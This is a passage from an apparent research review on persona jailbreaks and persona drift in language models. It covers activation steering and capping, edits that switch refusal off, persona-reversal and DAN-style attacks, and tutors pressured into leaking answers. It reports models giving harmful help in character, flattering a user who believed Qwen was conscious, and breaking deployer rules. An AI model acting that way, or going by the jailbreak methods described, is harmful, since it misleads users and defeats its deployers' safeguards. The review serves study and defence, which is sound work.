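The difference between inferring a character and copying a pattern is partly a matter of degree. Saying no to one kind of statement is plainly a pattern, but giving reckless advice about anything is broad enough to count as a disposition, and someone who always did this would seem to have rather bad values. It is therefore useful to test how far the change extends beyond what the examples showed, and whether it extends in the directions a real character's would.

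In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question was from a fine-tuned model's training data, using the original model's internal activity. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been prompted to play an evil persona showed no such trend. Li and colleagues therefore argue that the effects of narrow training spread outwards from the training data, and that the training doesn't switch the model to an evil character.

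The contrast with prompted personas may be less clear than it looks. The main test set included only questions that a model with an evil prompt had already answered harmfully. That selection would tend to hide any differences in how prompted personas respond to different questions.

Nobody seems to have run the same test on examples in the context, but Liu and colleagues' results allow a crude version of it. When they removed every question related to the examples, Gemini's rate of harmful answers barely fell, which looks more like the effect of a prompted persona than of fine-tuning. However, subject matter is only a rough proxy for distance inside the model, and harmful answers did not increase on about 40% of the unrelated questions.

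The personality questionnaires could provide a sharper test of whether a model infers a character or only learns to reverse its usual answers. Researchers would fill the context with a psychopath's answers, then ask about something on which a psychopath and the default assistant need not differ, such as an interest in science, for which Bigelow and colleagues already have a questionnaire. A model that had learned to reverse its answers would deny being interested, but playing a psychopath wouldn't call for that denial. If the model still expressed an interest in science but gave colder advice about a friend's illness, that would be good evidence that it had inferred a character, because neither answer would follow from the pattern in the examples.

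## Measurements of what changes inside the model

A model playing a villain and a model that has only stopped refusing can give the same harmful answer. With open models, researchers can look for a difference between the two by recording the model's internal activity as it reads and writes. They can also alter that activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Activations, directions and steering

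A language model breaks text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers (Qwen3-32B has 64). At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom means much by itself. But if researchers average the activations over many cheerful answers and subtract the average over many gloomy ones, they get a direction that roughly tracks how cheerful an answer is.

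Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, which averaged (9, 4) when it answered as itself and (3, 4) when it played a character. The averages differ only in the first number, so that number roughly measures role-play. An answer at (5, 7) scores 5, which is closer to the role-play average of 3 than to 9. In a real model, the direction from one average to the other combines thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

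An answer's position on such a scale only correlates with how the model behaves. Steering tests for causation by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running. If the same prompt then gets a different answer, the direction influences behaviour. But the direction may also capture traits other than the one it is named after. If the cheerful answers were also shorter, steering towards cheerfulness might make answers shorter too.

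### Mapping 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues applied this method to personas in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asks how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A grading model picked out the answers in which the tested model had really taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers.

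The Assistant Axis is the model's average activity when it answers questions as the default assistant, minus its average activity when it answers the same questions in all the roles it fully played. Activity higher on the axis is more like the default assistant's and less like role-play in general.

The researchers based their choice of this direction on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction had roles like consultant, reviewer and analyst at one end and roles like bard, ghost and bohemian at the other. The default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, but nowhere near either end of any of the next nine. These models' characters therefore seem to differ internally mainly in how similar they are to the assistant. This result may depend partly on the list of roles,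 which included many fantastical ones. A list of 275 ordinary jobs might have produced a different leading direction.

The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When the researchers ran the tuned Gemma's answers through the version without post-training, they found nearly the same leading directions. Some similarity was expected because both versions processed identical text, but steering experiments also support a pretraining origin. When the researchers steered two models without post-training towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences like "My job is to", the completions described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious callings. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already represent.

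### Persona jailbreaks on open models

The researchers then reran persona jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues on the three models, using 1,100 persona-question pairs across 44 categories of harm. With the persona, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone. The grading model's labels matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers, so grading errors can't explain a gap this large. The rates with the persona are higher than the 36% to 61% that Shah and colleagues reported in 2023, but the graders and models were different, so the figures are hard to compare.

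Steering towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common. Mostly the models still answered the question, but harmlessly. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some of the models. When Llama, playing an eco-extremist, was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators with it.

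Steering seems to have restored the default assistant's way of answering, which supports the view that the persona had changed what the model said as well as whether it refused. If the jailbreak had only switched off refusal and steering had switched it back on, the steered models should have refused, although the default assistant would have answered many of these questions harmlessly anyway.

Some of the steered answers suggest that steering may work partly by making the model attend less to the persona prompt. When Qwen, playing a human trafficker, was asked how it identifies suitable targets, the steered model gave bland recruitment advice about qualifications and reference checks. If steering had restored the model's usual values, it would have objected to the question. Instead, it seems to have missed that the question was about trafficking.

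The researchers also steered the models away from the assistant, using 50 professional roles close to it. Normally a model in such a role still describes itself as an AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba lab that developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role. Steering away from the assistant during the jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, though the rate had limited room to rise.

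### Angels and demons

A model can move away from its default assistant persona without becoming harmful, so Lu and colleagues measured the two separately. They gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and recorded its position on the axis as it answered. Then they asked it a harmful question. They used ten opening questions per role and 440 harmful questions, which made 2,750 openings and over a million pairings.

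A model that stayed near the assistant end in its first answer very rarely gave a harmful second answer. Further away, the rate of harmful answers varied widely. Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with that rate (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

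This is hard to explain if every departure from the default assistant weakens refusal equally. It agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that heroes complied less than villains, and indicates that the difference doesn't depend only on how deeply the model is in character. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default, so it can't distinguish an angel from a demon. Some other part of the model's activity must determine which character it has moved to.

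The researchers think that moving away from the default assistant makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits, which seems about right. The results don't support the idea that playing any character is dangerous, since an angel, a bard and a hermit are also far from the default assistant.

### Activation capping

Steering every answer towards the assistant might make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a lighter intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model's position on the axis falls below a set level:

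h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. In the two-number example, v is (1, 0). If τ is 8, an activation of (5, 7) is 3 below the threshold, so the formula adds 3 along the axis and gives (8, 7), with the second number unchanged. The formula doesn't change an activation of (9, 7), which is already above the threshold.

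The researchers applied capping at eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, gave a figure of roughly 50% in its summary for general readers. Both figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the one that did best on these same tests. They reported no capping results for Gemma.

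A 60% reduction is large, but given the starting rates, it would still leave between 26% and 35% of answers harmful, many times the rate without a persona. So a model's position on the axis explains a good part of why these jailbreaks work, but a substantial part remains unexplained. Capping may also be a bigger intervention than it sounds, because the best threshold was close to the default assistant's average position, so it presumably changes many ordinary answers too.

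In one of the case studies, a user told Qwen to be an information broker who deals in insider trading. Without capping, Qwen took on the role and supplied unethical information. With capping, it still took on the role, but it either refused the harmful questions or redirected the user to legal alternatives. Qin and colleagues got a similar result by training a model to refuse in character. In both cases, the model could evidently play the role and still act on the default assistant's values.

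In the uncapped version of this conversation, mentioned earlier, Qwen drifted back to its default assistant persona as the user asked ordinary questions. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but once back in the normal range, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. This is decent evidence that the axis tracks something relevant to refusal, although half is far from a full recovery.

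### Moving away from the assistant without a request

A model can also move along the axis when nobody asks it to play a character. Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in long conversations. The three target models stayed mostly in the assistant's range when the user wanted help with code, but they drifted well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged and didn't encourage the belief.

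Nobody had described a character to Qwen in that conversation, so a model can evidently drift from its default assistant character without an attack. The user's latest message alone predicted a model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (R² = 0.10). This suggests that a model's position depends more on the current message than on evidence built up over the conversation, which is not quite what we would expect from the Bayesian account of character selection. But each message also reflects the conversation before it, so the result doesn't rule that account out.

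### Whether the model still registers the harm

The other main study, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* by Chowdhury, Chang and Li, looks at refusal rather than character. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on 920 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The four role-play prompts each cast the model as a professional, such as a military intelligence officer or a historical analyst. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests without role-play, depending on the model and the collection, and 0% to 10.4% with it.

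To find out what had changed, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the harmful requests and subtracted the average over the matched harmless ones. The result, the harmful–benign contrast, is a rough measure of how differently the model processes the two kinds of request. They measured it across the words of the request and at the tokens just before the model starts its answer, where a decision to refuse ought to show up.

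They then compared the contrast with role-play (δ) to the contrast without it (r):

score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as usual along its usual direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. For example, if r is (10, 0) and δ is (1, 2), the score is 10/100, or 0.1. The contrast still exists in this case, but it is small and points mostly in another direction.

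The table gives the range over three models in their later layers.

| Collection | At the request, when role-play removed the refusal | Where the answer begins, when role-play removed the refusal | Where the answer begins, when the model still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

When a jailbreak worked, most of the contrast remained at the request but little of it remained where the answer began. More of it remained when the model still refused. Qwen3 14B isn't in the table because it had no refusals under role-play to compare, but its scores followed the same pattern (0.76 and 0.07 on AdvBench). Letting it reason before answering reduced its rate of harmful compliance on AdvBench only from 97.4% to 91.6%.

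The researchers call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. It looks like the internal counterpart of the reasoning traces that Qin and colleagues examined.

### Switching refusal on and off

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations where the answer begins. When they added back the part of the contrast that role-play had removed, refusal returned for up to 100% of the requests. When they removed or reversed the contrast in harmful requests without role-play, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them.

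The second result is good evidence that refusal can fail by itself, since nothing in those prompts suggested a character. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the researchers chose the best of many layers and strengths and tested each edit on the same requests they had used to construct it. When the model didn't refuse, it may also have given a useless answer rather than a harmful one.

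In a related test, the researchers removed the average effect that the scenario part of the prompt had on the activations. Harmful compliance fell sharply, but the edit did not restore the models' judgement about which requests to refuse. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which came close to refusing everything.

A more precise edit, in which the researchers replaced the output of just three of Llama's attention heads (components that move information between tokens), did better. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on 258 requests, and refusals of harmless requests barely changed. Editing random groups of three other heads had no such effect. Refusal under this prompt therefore seems to depend heavily on a small part of the model, which fits a separate habit better than a wholesale change of character. But the edit may not have left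 the model useful. Before any editing, only 14.3% of its answers to harmless requests under the same prompt were useful, and over half were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

The researchers suspected that these heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Llama refused every sampled request when the prompt told it to carry out the activity, and complied with 53% to 81% when told to analyse it. But moving the heads' outputs between two differently worded analysis prompts also changed the results, so the heads' function remains unclear.

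### Reasons for caution about the contrast

Part of the main result follows from how these models work. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so instructions that come after the request can't affect the activations at the request, only later ones, including those where the answer begins. The contrast would therefore survive at the request to some extent even if the model had fully adopted its role. The researchers acknowledge this and say their comparison doesn't isolate a failure to pass information along.

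The difference between successful and failed jailbreaks is safer evidence because it is measured at the same position in both. The difference persisted when the researchers used a common reference for both groups and excluded prompts with very few refusals. It is still a correlation, and the researchers say they haven't shown that their edits work through this difference.

In the main comparison, the plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models came with a system prompt calling the model a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts didn't. Removing that sentence could explain some of the fall in refusals. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Gemma showed the same pattern (0.80 at the request and 0.11 where the answer began) and its format doesn't allow a system prompt in either condition.

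Nobody independently checked the harmless counterparts, and at least two of the AdvBench ones were faulty. The grading is a larger concern. In the main comparison, the researchers used a list of typical phrases to identify refusals from three of the models. A language model graded the later experiments, and the researchers did not have people check a representative sample of its judgements.

### What the persona contributes

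The role-play prompts had three parts: a persona with its assignment, a scenario around the request, and instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination on 457 requests while holding the system prompt constant. On average across the four models, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7.

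This comparison somewhat understates the persona's effect, which looks minor in these figures. The persona was added last, when compliance was already high, so it had much less room to make a difference than the other two parts. The paper's full results for three of the models show how much the order matters.

| Rest of the prompt | Harmful compliance without the persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|
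| Request only | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Task instructions | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and task instructions | 65.8% | 80.2% |

The persona had almost no effect by itself, but it added 31 points when combined with the scenario and about 24 when combined with the instructions. Averaged over every order of adding the three parts, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points between the plain request and the full prompt, the scenario for about 24, and the instructions for 27. The persona therefore matters least, but by a smaller margin than the first comparison suggests.

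The persona's effect also varied between models. In separate runs with two of the four prompts, adding the persona to the other parts raised harmful compliance by about 4 points in Llama and 12 in Gemma, but lowered it by 7 in Qwen2.5 and 9 in Qwen3. Undoing the persona's average effect on the activations reduced compliance by 16 points in Gemma and had almost no effect in either Qwen model.

Uncertain grading matters more for the persona than for the other parts. The grader marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. If all of those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's average effect could change from a rise of 12.4 points to a fall of 26.5, while the larger effects of the scenario and the instructions would remain positive. The errors are very unlikely to all go in that direction, but the sign of the persona's effect is less certain than its narrow confidence interval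 of 10.8 to 14.0 points suggests.

Counting only refusals would also have missed a difference in how often the models gave harmful help. They refused about equally often when the prompt combined the persona with the scenario (23.6%) and when it combined the scenario with the instructions (23.7%), but they gave harmful help 50.5% of the time in the first case and 65.8% in the second. In the first case, about a quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

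### Professionals and villains

Qin and colleagues found that for villains, the persona mattered more than the scenario and raised Qwen3-32B's compliance by 32 points. In the newer study, adding a professional persona to a plain request raised compliance by less than 4 points.

The difference most likely arises because the personas imply very different things about the speaker. A villain's persona implies that the speaker has no objection to harm, so the prompt doesn't have to give any other reason to answer. An intelligence officer or a historian is a respectable person with no obvious wish to hurt anyone, so the scenario and the instructions have to supply a reason, and the persona mostly makes that reason more believable. This would explain why the professional persona had so little effect until the prompt contained one of the other parts.

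The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models and graders. Qin and colleagues' tasks also already contained persuasion, so the villain personas weren't tested on their own either. In the newer study, the persona segment included the professional's assignment as well as a description of the person. Testing villains and professionals in the same scenarios would settle the matter fairly easily.

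### A change of character, a failure of refusal, or both

The two studies seem to support different explanations partly because they tested different kinds of prompt. Many of the personas that Lu and colleagues took from Shah and colleagues had repugnant values, and the questions invited the model to express them. To answer these harmfully, the model has to change what it says. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the speaker respectable and made openly harmful requests, which the default assistant usually refuses, so a successful prompt mainly has to stop the model from refusing.

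The evidence that the first kind of prompt changes the model's character is fairly good. The angel and the demon behaved differently at the same distance from the assistant, and steering changed the content of answers more than it increased refusals. But this is only evidence that the model speaks and complies as the character would. Neither study tested whether its judgement on other matters had changed. The data for such a test may already exist, because every model answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, and many of those questions ask for opinions. Researchers could check whether the opinions fit each character, including on subjects that its description doesn't mention.

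For the second kind, the simpler explanation is that refusal failed. The edits that stopped refusals without role-play show that this can happen. The contrast still appears at the request, but this is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because a real intelligence officer would also recognise a harmful request.

The two studies may also have measured the same process in different ways. The Assistant Axis is an average difference between the default assistant and hundreds of characters, and a readiness to refuse could easily be part of that difference. If so, moving a model away from the assistant would weaken refusal as a side effect, and capping would partly restore it. Researchers could test this by capping a model during a role-play jailbreak and measuring whether the harmful–benign contrast returns at the start of the answer. Both methods work on open models of moderate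 size, so the experiment wouldn't be expensive. Its implications for the leading commercial models would be less clear, because Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and switched off Qwen's reasoning.

A more basic limitation is that some personas developers install on purpose are already close to the default assistant on the axis. The five roles closest to the assistant end of the leading direction include the tutor in Llama and the researcher in Gemma. A developer monitoring the axis would probably notice if a tutor turned into a demon. But a tutor that gives a pleading student the answers has reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant, so its position on the axis would hardly change, or would even rise, and capping would not prevent the lapse.

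## Experiments that try to displace a benign persona set by a prompt

A model can drop a persona that a company set in the system prompt, even though users can't edit that prompt. It may return to the default assistant or take on another character, perhaps the opposite of the one the company wanted. Researchers have mostly studied how models return to the default by running long conversations, and how they shift to an opposite character by attacking the persona.

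### Pushing a personality towards its opposite

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a personality in the system prompt and measured how far a user's text could reverse it. Their example system prompt describes a friendly, confident and optimistic person and tells the model to keep this persona even if a user maliciously tries to change it. The attack used a user message containing many answers to a personality questionnaire, written as someone with the opposite personality would answer.

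The researchers measured personality with the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and anger). The model rated statements about itself, which gave each trait a value from 1 to 5 before and after the attack. The score is:

score = 100/(4k) × Σ max(0, dᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ))

Here k is the number of traits the attacker wants to change, Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the values of trait i before and after the attack, and dᵢ is 1 if the attacker wants to raise the trait and −1 if they want to lower it. The 4 is the largest possible change on a five-point scale. If the attacker wants to lower agreeableness and it falls 3.6 points, from 5 to 1.4, the score is 100 × 3.6/4 = 90. A trait that moves the wrong way counts as zero.

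The table gives scores on the Big Five Inventory, one of three questionnaires in the study. For comparison, it includes results for a DAN-style message that openly ordered the model to become the opposite character and for a message full of unrelated text.

| Model | Opposite questionnaire answers | Open order to switch | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.58 | 92.46 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 89.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
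| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.28 | 32.28 | 3.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.31 | 61.83 | 2.78 |
| o3-mini | 76.72 | 73.51 | 1.63 |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.83 | 70.56 | 1.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.78 | 80.63 | 1.74 |
| ChatHaruhi | 44.97 | 37.67 | 6.89 |

GPT-4o ignored the open order, but its answers almost reversed after the examples. It probably resisted the open order because it recognised a well-known kind of attack, as ChatGPT apparently did after OpenAI's update in November 2023. It is less likely that GPT-4o was simply following the deployer's instructions, because two disguised versions of the order scored 90 and 87 on it.

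The persona of ChatHaruhi, a model built for role-play, shifted least. Sandhan and colleagues credit its training on fixed characters and the way it looks up a character's lines before it answers. That is plausible, and it would suggest that training can hold a persona more firmly than a prompt does. However, a model that followed the original system prompt only loosely would start nearer the middle of the scale and have less room to shift, which would also produce a low score. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

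### What the examples had to contain

Unrelated text hardly moved any model, so length alone doesn't displace a persona. The researchers also tried gloomy, withdrawn prose that evoked the opposite personality without any questions and answers. They conclude that this failed, and it did on GPT-4o (0.56) and o3-mini (2.78), but it scored 22.90 on Llama 4 Maverick and 34.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the latter equivalent to about 1.4 points on every trait. So a change of mood in the conversation was enough to shift the persona noticeably in some models.

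A smaller experiment on four models used ten examples to try to make an extraverted persona introverted. Introverted answers to questions about extraversion came close to fully reversing the persona. Random answers to the same questions scored between 10 and 40. Callous answers to questions about agreeableness scored only 1 to 10, so a model still described itself as outgoing after answers written for it had expressed a lack of compassion.

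This last result helps with a question raised by the personality questionnaires in many-shot conditioning, where a model could succeed just by reversing its usual answers. A model that had learned to reverse everything should have reversed its answers about extraversion too. The model might instead have learned a narrower rule, to reverse answers about kindness. Or it might have inferred a callous speaker, who need not be shy, since agreeableness and extraversion correlate only weakly in people, at about 0.26.

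Other results look more like the model inferring a character. When Sandhan and colleagues used examples to push GPT-4o's extraversion up or down, its other traits moved as well, although the examples didn't mention them. Across their tests of this kind, extraversion correlated with openness at 0.94 and with neuroticism at −0.88, compared with 0.43 and −0.36 in people. When made less extraverted, the model seems to have followed a stereotype of withdrawn people as incurious and anxious. However, a correlation measures how consistently two traits move together, so even these high values could reflect small changes. More examples also pushed the targeted trait further, as with the many-shot power law.

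### Whether a reversed questionnaire means reversed values

Big Five traits aren't values. A shy, anxious tutor can be as honest as a cheerful one, and as determined to make students think for themselves. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are closer to values, since they cover compassion and reliability, but the questionnaires record only the model's self-descriptions. The attack and the test also share a format, so the model may just be continuing a pattern, as in many-shot conditioning.

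There is good evidence that such self-descriptions are poor guides to what models do. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported a gap between self-descriptions and behaviour in open models. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues looked for a link in 11 models under favourable conditions, with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation. They tested risk-taking in a card game, giving in to a group's wrong answer, consistency of stated confidence, and implicit bias. On the first three tasks, even the best-matched Big Five trait correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. Such correlations are also weak in people, but can reach about 0.20.

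Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it much better. For example, a model's answer about whether it intended to turn over cards carefully helped predict how it then played. The average correlation across the three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in people. But when the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for the task that measured giving in to the group, which suggests that the model had partly been matching its behaviour to the answers it had just written. Persona prompts made models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

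We can't tell from these correlations what happens when someone reverses a whole personality. In their main comparisons, Kocielnik and colleagues kept the persona constant and varied the sampling settings and the wording of the system prompt, so the traits probably changed far less than they do under attack. A drop in a trait score from 5 to 1.4 might affect behaviour even if a drop from 4.2 to 4.0 doesn't.

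A questionnaire designed for language models did little better. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits such as refusing too often, and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed much better with other models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), which is a reason for caution about persona studies that rely only on model graders.

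### Tutoring, mental health and customer support

Sandhan and colleagues partly addressed this objection by testing four of their models in realistic settings. They wrote 30 to 45 scenarios about tutoring, mental health support and customer service, and collected replies with and without the attack. GPT-5 and human annotators rated how well each reply showed a particular trait, such as agreeableness. The annotators saw the two replies in random order, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-5's (r = 0.87).

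The attack was much weaker here. The highest scores were about 30, for Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which had scored 82 and 96 on the questionnaire. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less. A score of 30 is a change of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, which a student or patient might well notice but which is far from a reversal. The paper's claim that the attack "reliably manipulates personas" in these settings seems too strong.

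The ratings also measured the manner of a reply more than whether it served the role's purpose. A tutor that became curt would lose points for agreeableness even if it still refused to give away the answer, while one that cheerfully gave away every answer might lose none. For a mental health assistant, manner is a larger part of the job, so the same loss of warmth would matter more.

Under attack, the models' accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions fell by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so a company that looked only at ordinary performance figures might not notice the change.

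The researchers tried three defences. Adding five questionnaire answers that fitted the original persona slowed the shift but didn't stop it. Warnings about attempts to change the persona worked best at first, but failed once the attack was long enough. Rewording the user's text gave inconsistent results because a paraphrase can preserve the suggestion it was meant to remove. These results are roughly what we would expect from Wolf and colleagues' theorem about well-behaved opening prompts.

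### Characters that fade with nobody attacking them

Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied personas in conversations where nobody was trying to make the model drop them. Seven models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as travel plans or a shortbread recipe.

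The researchers paused each conversation at ten points and asked test questions in separate copies of it, so the questions didn't affect the rest of the conversation. They also ran the same conversations without a persona to show what the default assistant would do.

Fidelity to the character declined on all three measures, which were knowledge, style and staying in character. It declined faster when the user wanted help. The models' personality traits shifted from the character's towards the default assistant's. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the default's had fallen by 41%. The conversations fitted within every model's context window, so the models hadn't lost the system prompt. Larger models held their characters better, but the decline was still significant in the largest.

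Refusal rates changed in the same way. At first, models playing these characters complied with unsafe requests more often than the default assistant did, but they refused more as the conversation went on, until their refusal rate was close to the default's. For example, when asked about hurting someone, Gemma 3 27B answered in Lestat's voice at the start but flatly refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, refusals of harmless requests also rose. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, the same model at first discussed how to stage a massacre for a television show, but later refused to, even for fiction.

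The researchers suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the persona description, while the habits from training stay just as strong. The evidence that earlier replies give about the character could also explain the difference between the two kinds of conversation. A model playing a vampire has little chance to sound like one when writing a shortbread recipe, and each assistant-like reply makes the next one more likely. But the persona also faded in the interviews, where a hundred replies in character should have strengthened it on a simple count of evidence. Something besides the evidence in the replies must therefore contribute. Perhaps models give less weight to a system prompt as it gets further back in the conversation.

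All eight characters in this study came from films, books or television, so no model played a tutor. A flamboyant character has more distinctive traits to lose than a tutor does, though it could still be easy to make a tutor break its rule against giving answers.

### What each direction means for a well-meant persona

A model playing a villain becomes safer when it is pushed back towards its default assistant persona. When the original persona was benign, the harm depends on how the deployer wanted it to differ from the default. A support agent that loses its cheerful catchphrases is still useful. A tutor that returns to the default starts answering students' questions outright, which defeats its purpose even if every answer is correct and polite. A model imitating a trusted researcher would give an ordinary assistant's opinion under the researcher's name. That opinion might be sensible,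 but it wouldn't be the researcher's judgement, which is what the user asked for.

Replacing a benign persona with its opposite could do more damage than a return to the default. A hostile mental health assistant is worse than a generic one, and an imitated researcher who had come to favour reckless experiments would be worse than a bland one. But somebody usually has to supply contrary text to produce the opposite character, whereas a long conversation is enough to bring back the default. The default is also not entirely fixed, since it drifts along the Assistant Axis in some long conversations.

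Sandhan and colleagues' score can't always distinguish a return to the model's default behaviour from a shift past it. Suppose a persona rates itself 5 for agreeableness, and the same model with no persona rates itself 4. An attack that only returned the model to its default would score 25. An attack that scores 90 must have pushed the model far past its default, because default assistants don't normally describe themselves as hostile and careless. But some of the shifts in the realistic scenarios, where the scores were 30 at most, could be a return to ordinary assistant behaviour. Testing the models with no persona in the same scenarios would show how much of the shift this explains.

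### Students who want the answer

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested a tutor's main rule, which is to guide the student and never reveal the solution. They gave tutor models this instruction and the solution to each of 240 mathematics word problems. Simulated students then tried six kinds of pressure, including blunt demands, distress, flattery and deliberate wrong answers.

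The most effective tactic was to make up a reason why revealing the answer would be good teaching. The tutor then revealed the answer in 74% of conversations on average, and the tactic took about five turns when it worked. Emotional pressure was the least effective, and took nearly ten turns on average when it worked.

These were mostly small open models, so current commercial tutors may do better. The result is still more relevant to a tutor's values than a personality questionnaire, because it measures whether the tutor does what its deployer asked. It also shows why the cause of a lapse can be unclear. A tutor that gives in to a blunt demand has probably reverted to the default assistant's habit of answering, but one that accepts a false claim about teaching may only have been deceived.

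Zhao and colleagues found that two fairly simple defences reduced answer leaks. In one, the tutor reasoned about how to teach before it replied. In the other, a second model checked each reply for the answer, and a third model rewrote any reply that contained it. The checking model doesn't have to stay in character for the whole lesson, so it is less exposed to the student's persuasion.

The simulated difficult student is also a persona, and it drifted back towards helpfulness like the others. Models that the researchers had only told to behave badly often solved the problem or cooperated with the tutor instead, so the researchers had to fine-tune a model to keep pressuring the tutor.

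### When the persona prompt goes missing

A persona can also disappear because of an ordinary software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* grew out of a February 2026 incident with Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. After a series of automated check-ins, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't message the user. The software sent the persona prompt at the start of a session but, whenever the session resumed, kept the earlier conversation and left the prompt out.

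In tests that recreated the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the persona prompt every time. Varying the number of check-ins from one to 15 made no clear difference. Restoring the prompt brought back the Paul persona in all ten sessions tested.

The messages just before the test also mattered. After a lively exchange between Paul and a person, none of 20 sessions showed the problem, even without the prompt, whereas a single automated check-in caused it in all ten sessions tested. The check-ins contained almost nothing characteristic of Paul, so this may be another case of dull, practical messages weakening a persona faster than conversation about the character does.

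The loss was often hard to see. When the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, the agent replied normally, but in all ten sessions it called itself Claude when asked who was speaking. A company that checked only whether the conversation seemed sensible would have missed this. However, the experiment covered only one model and one piece of software. The software's own system prompt also remained in place, so the agent may have been following that prompt as well as returning to its default.

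### Reminders

If a persona fades because its description is now far back in the conversation, repeating the description should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models rated the symptoms the student had shown in those messages, on a scale from 0 to 54.

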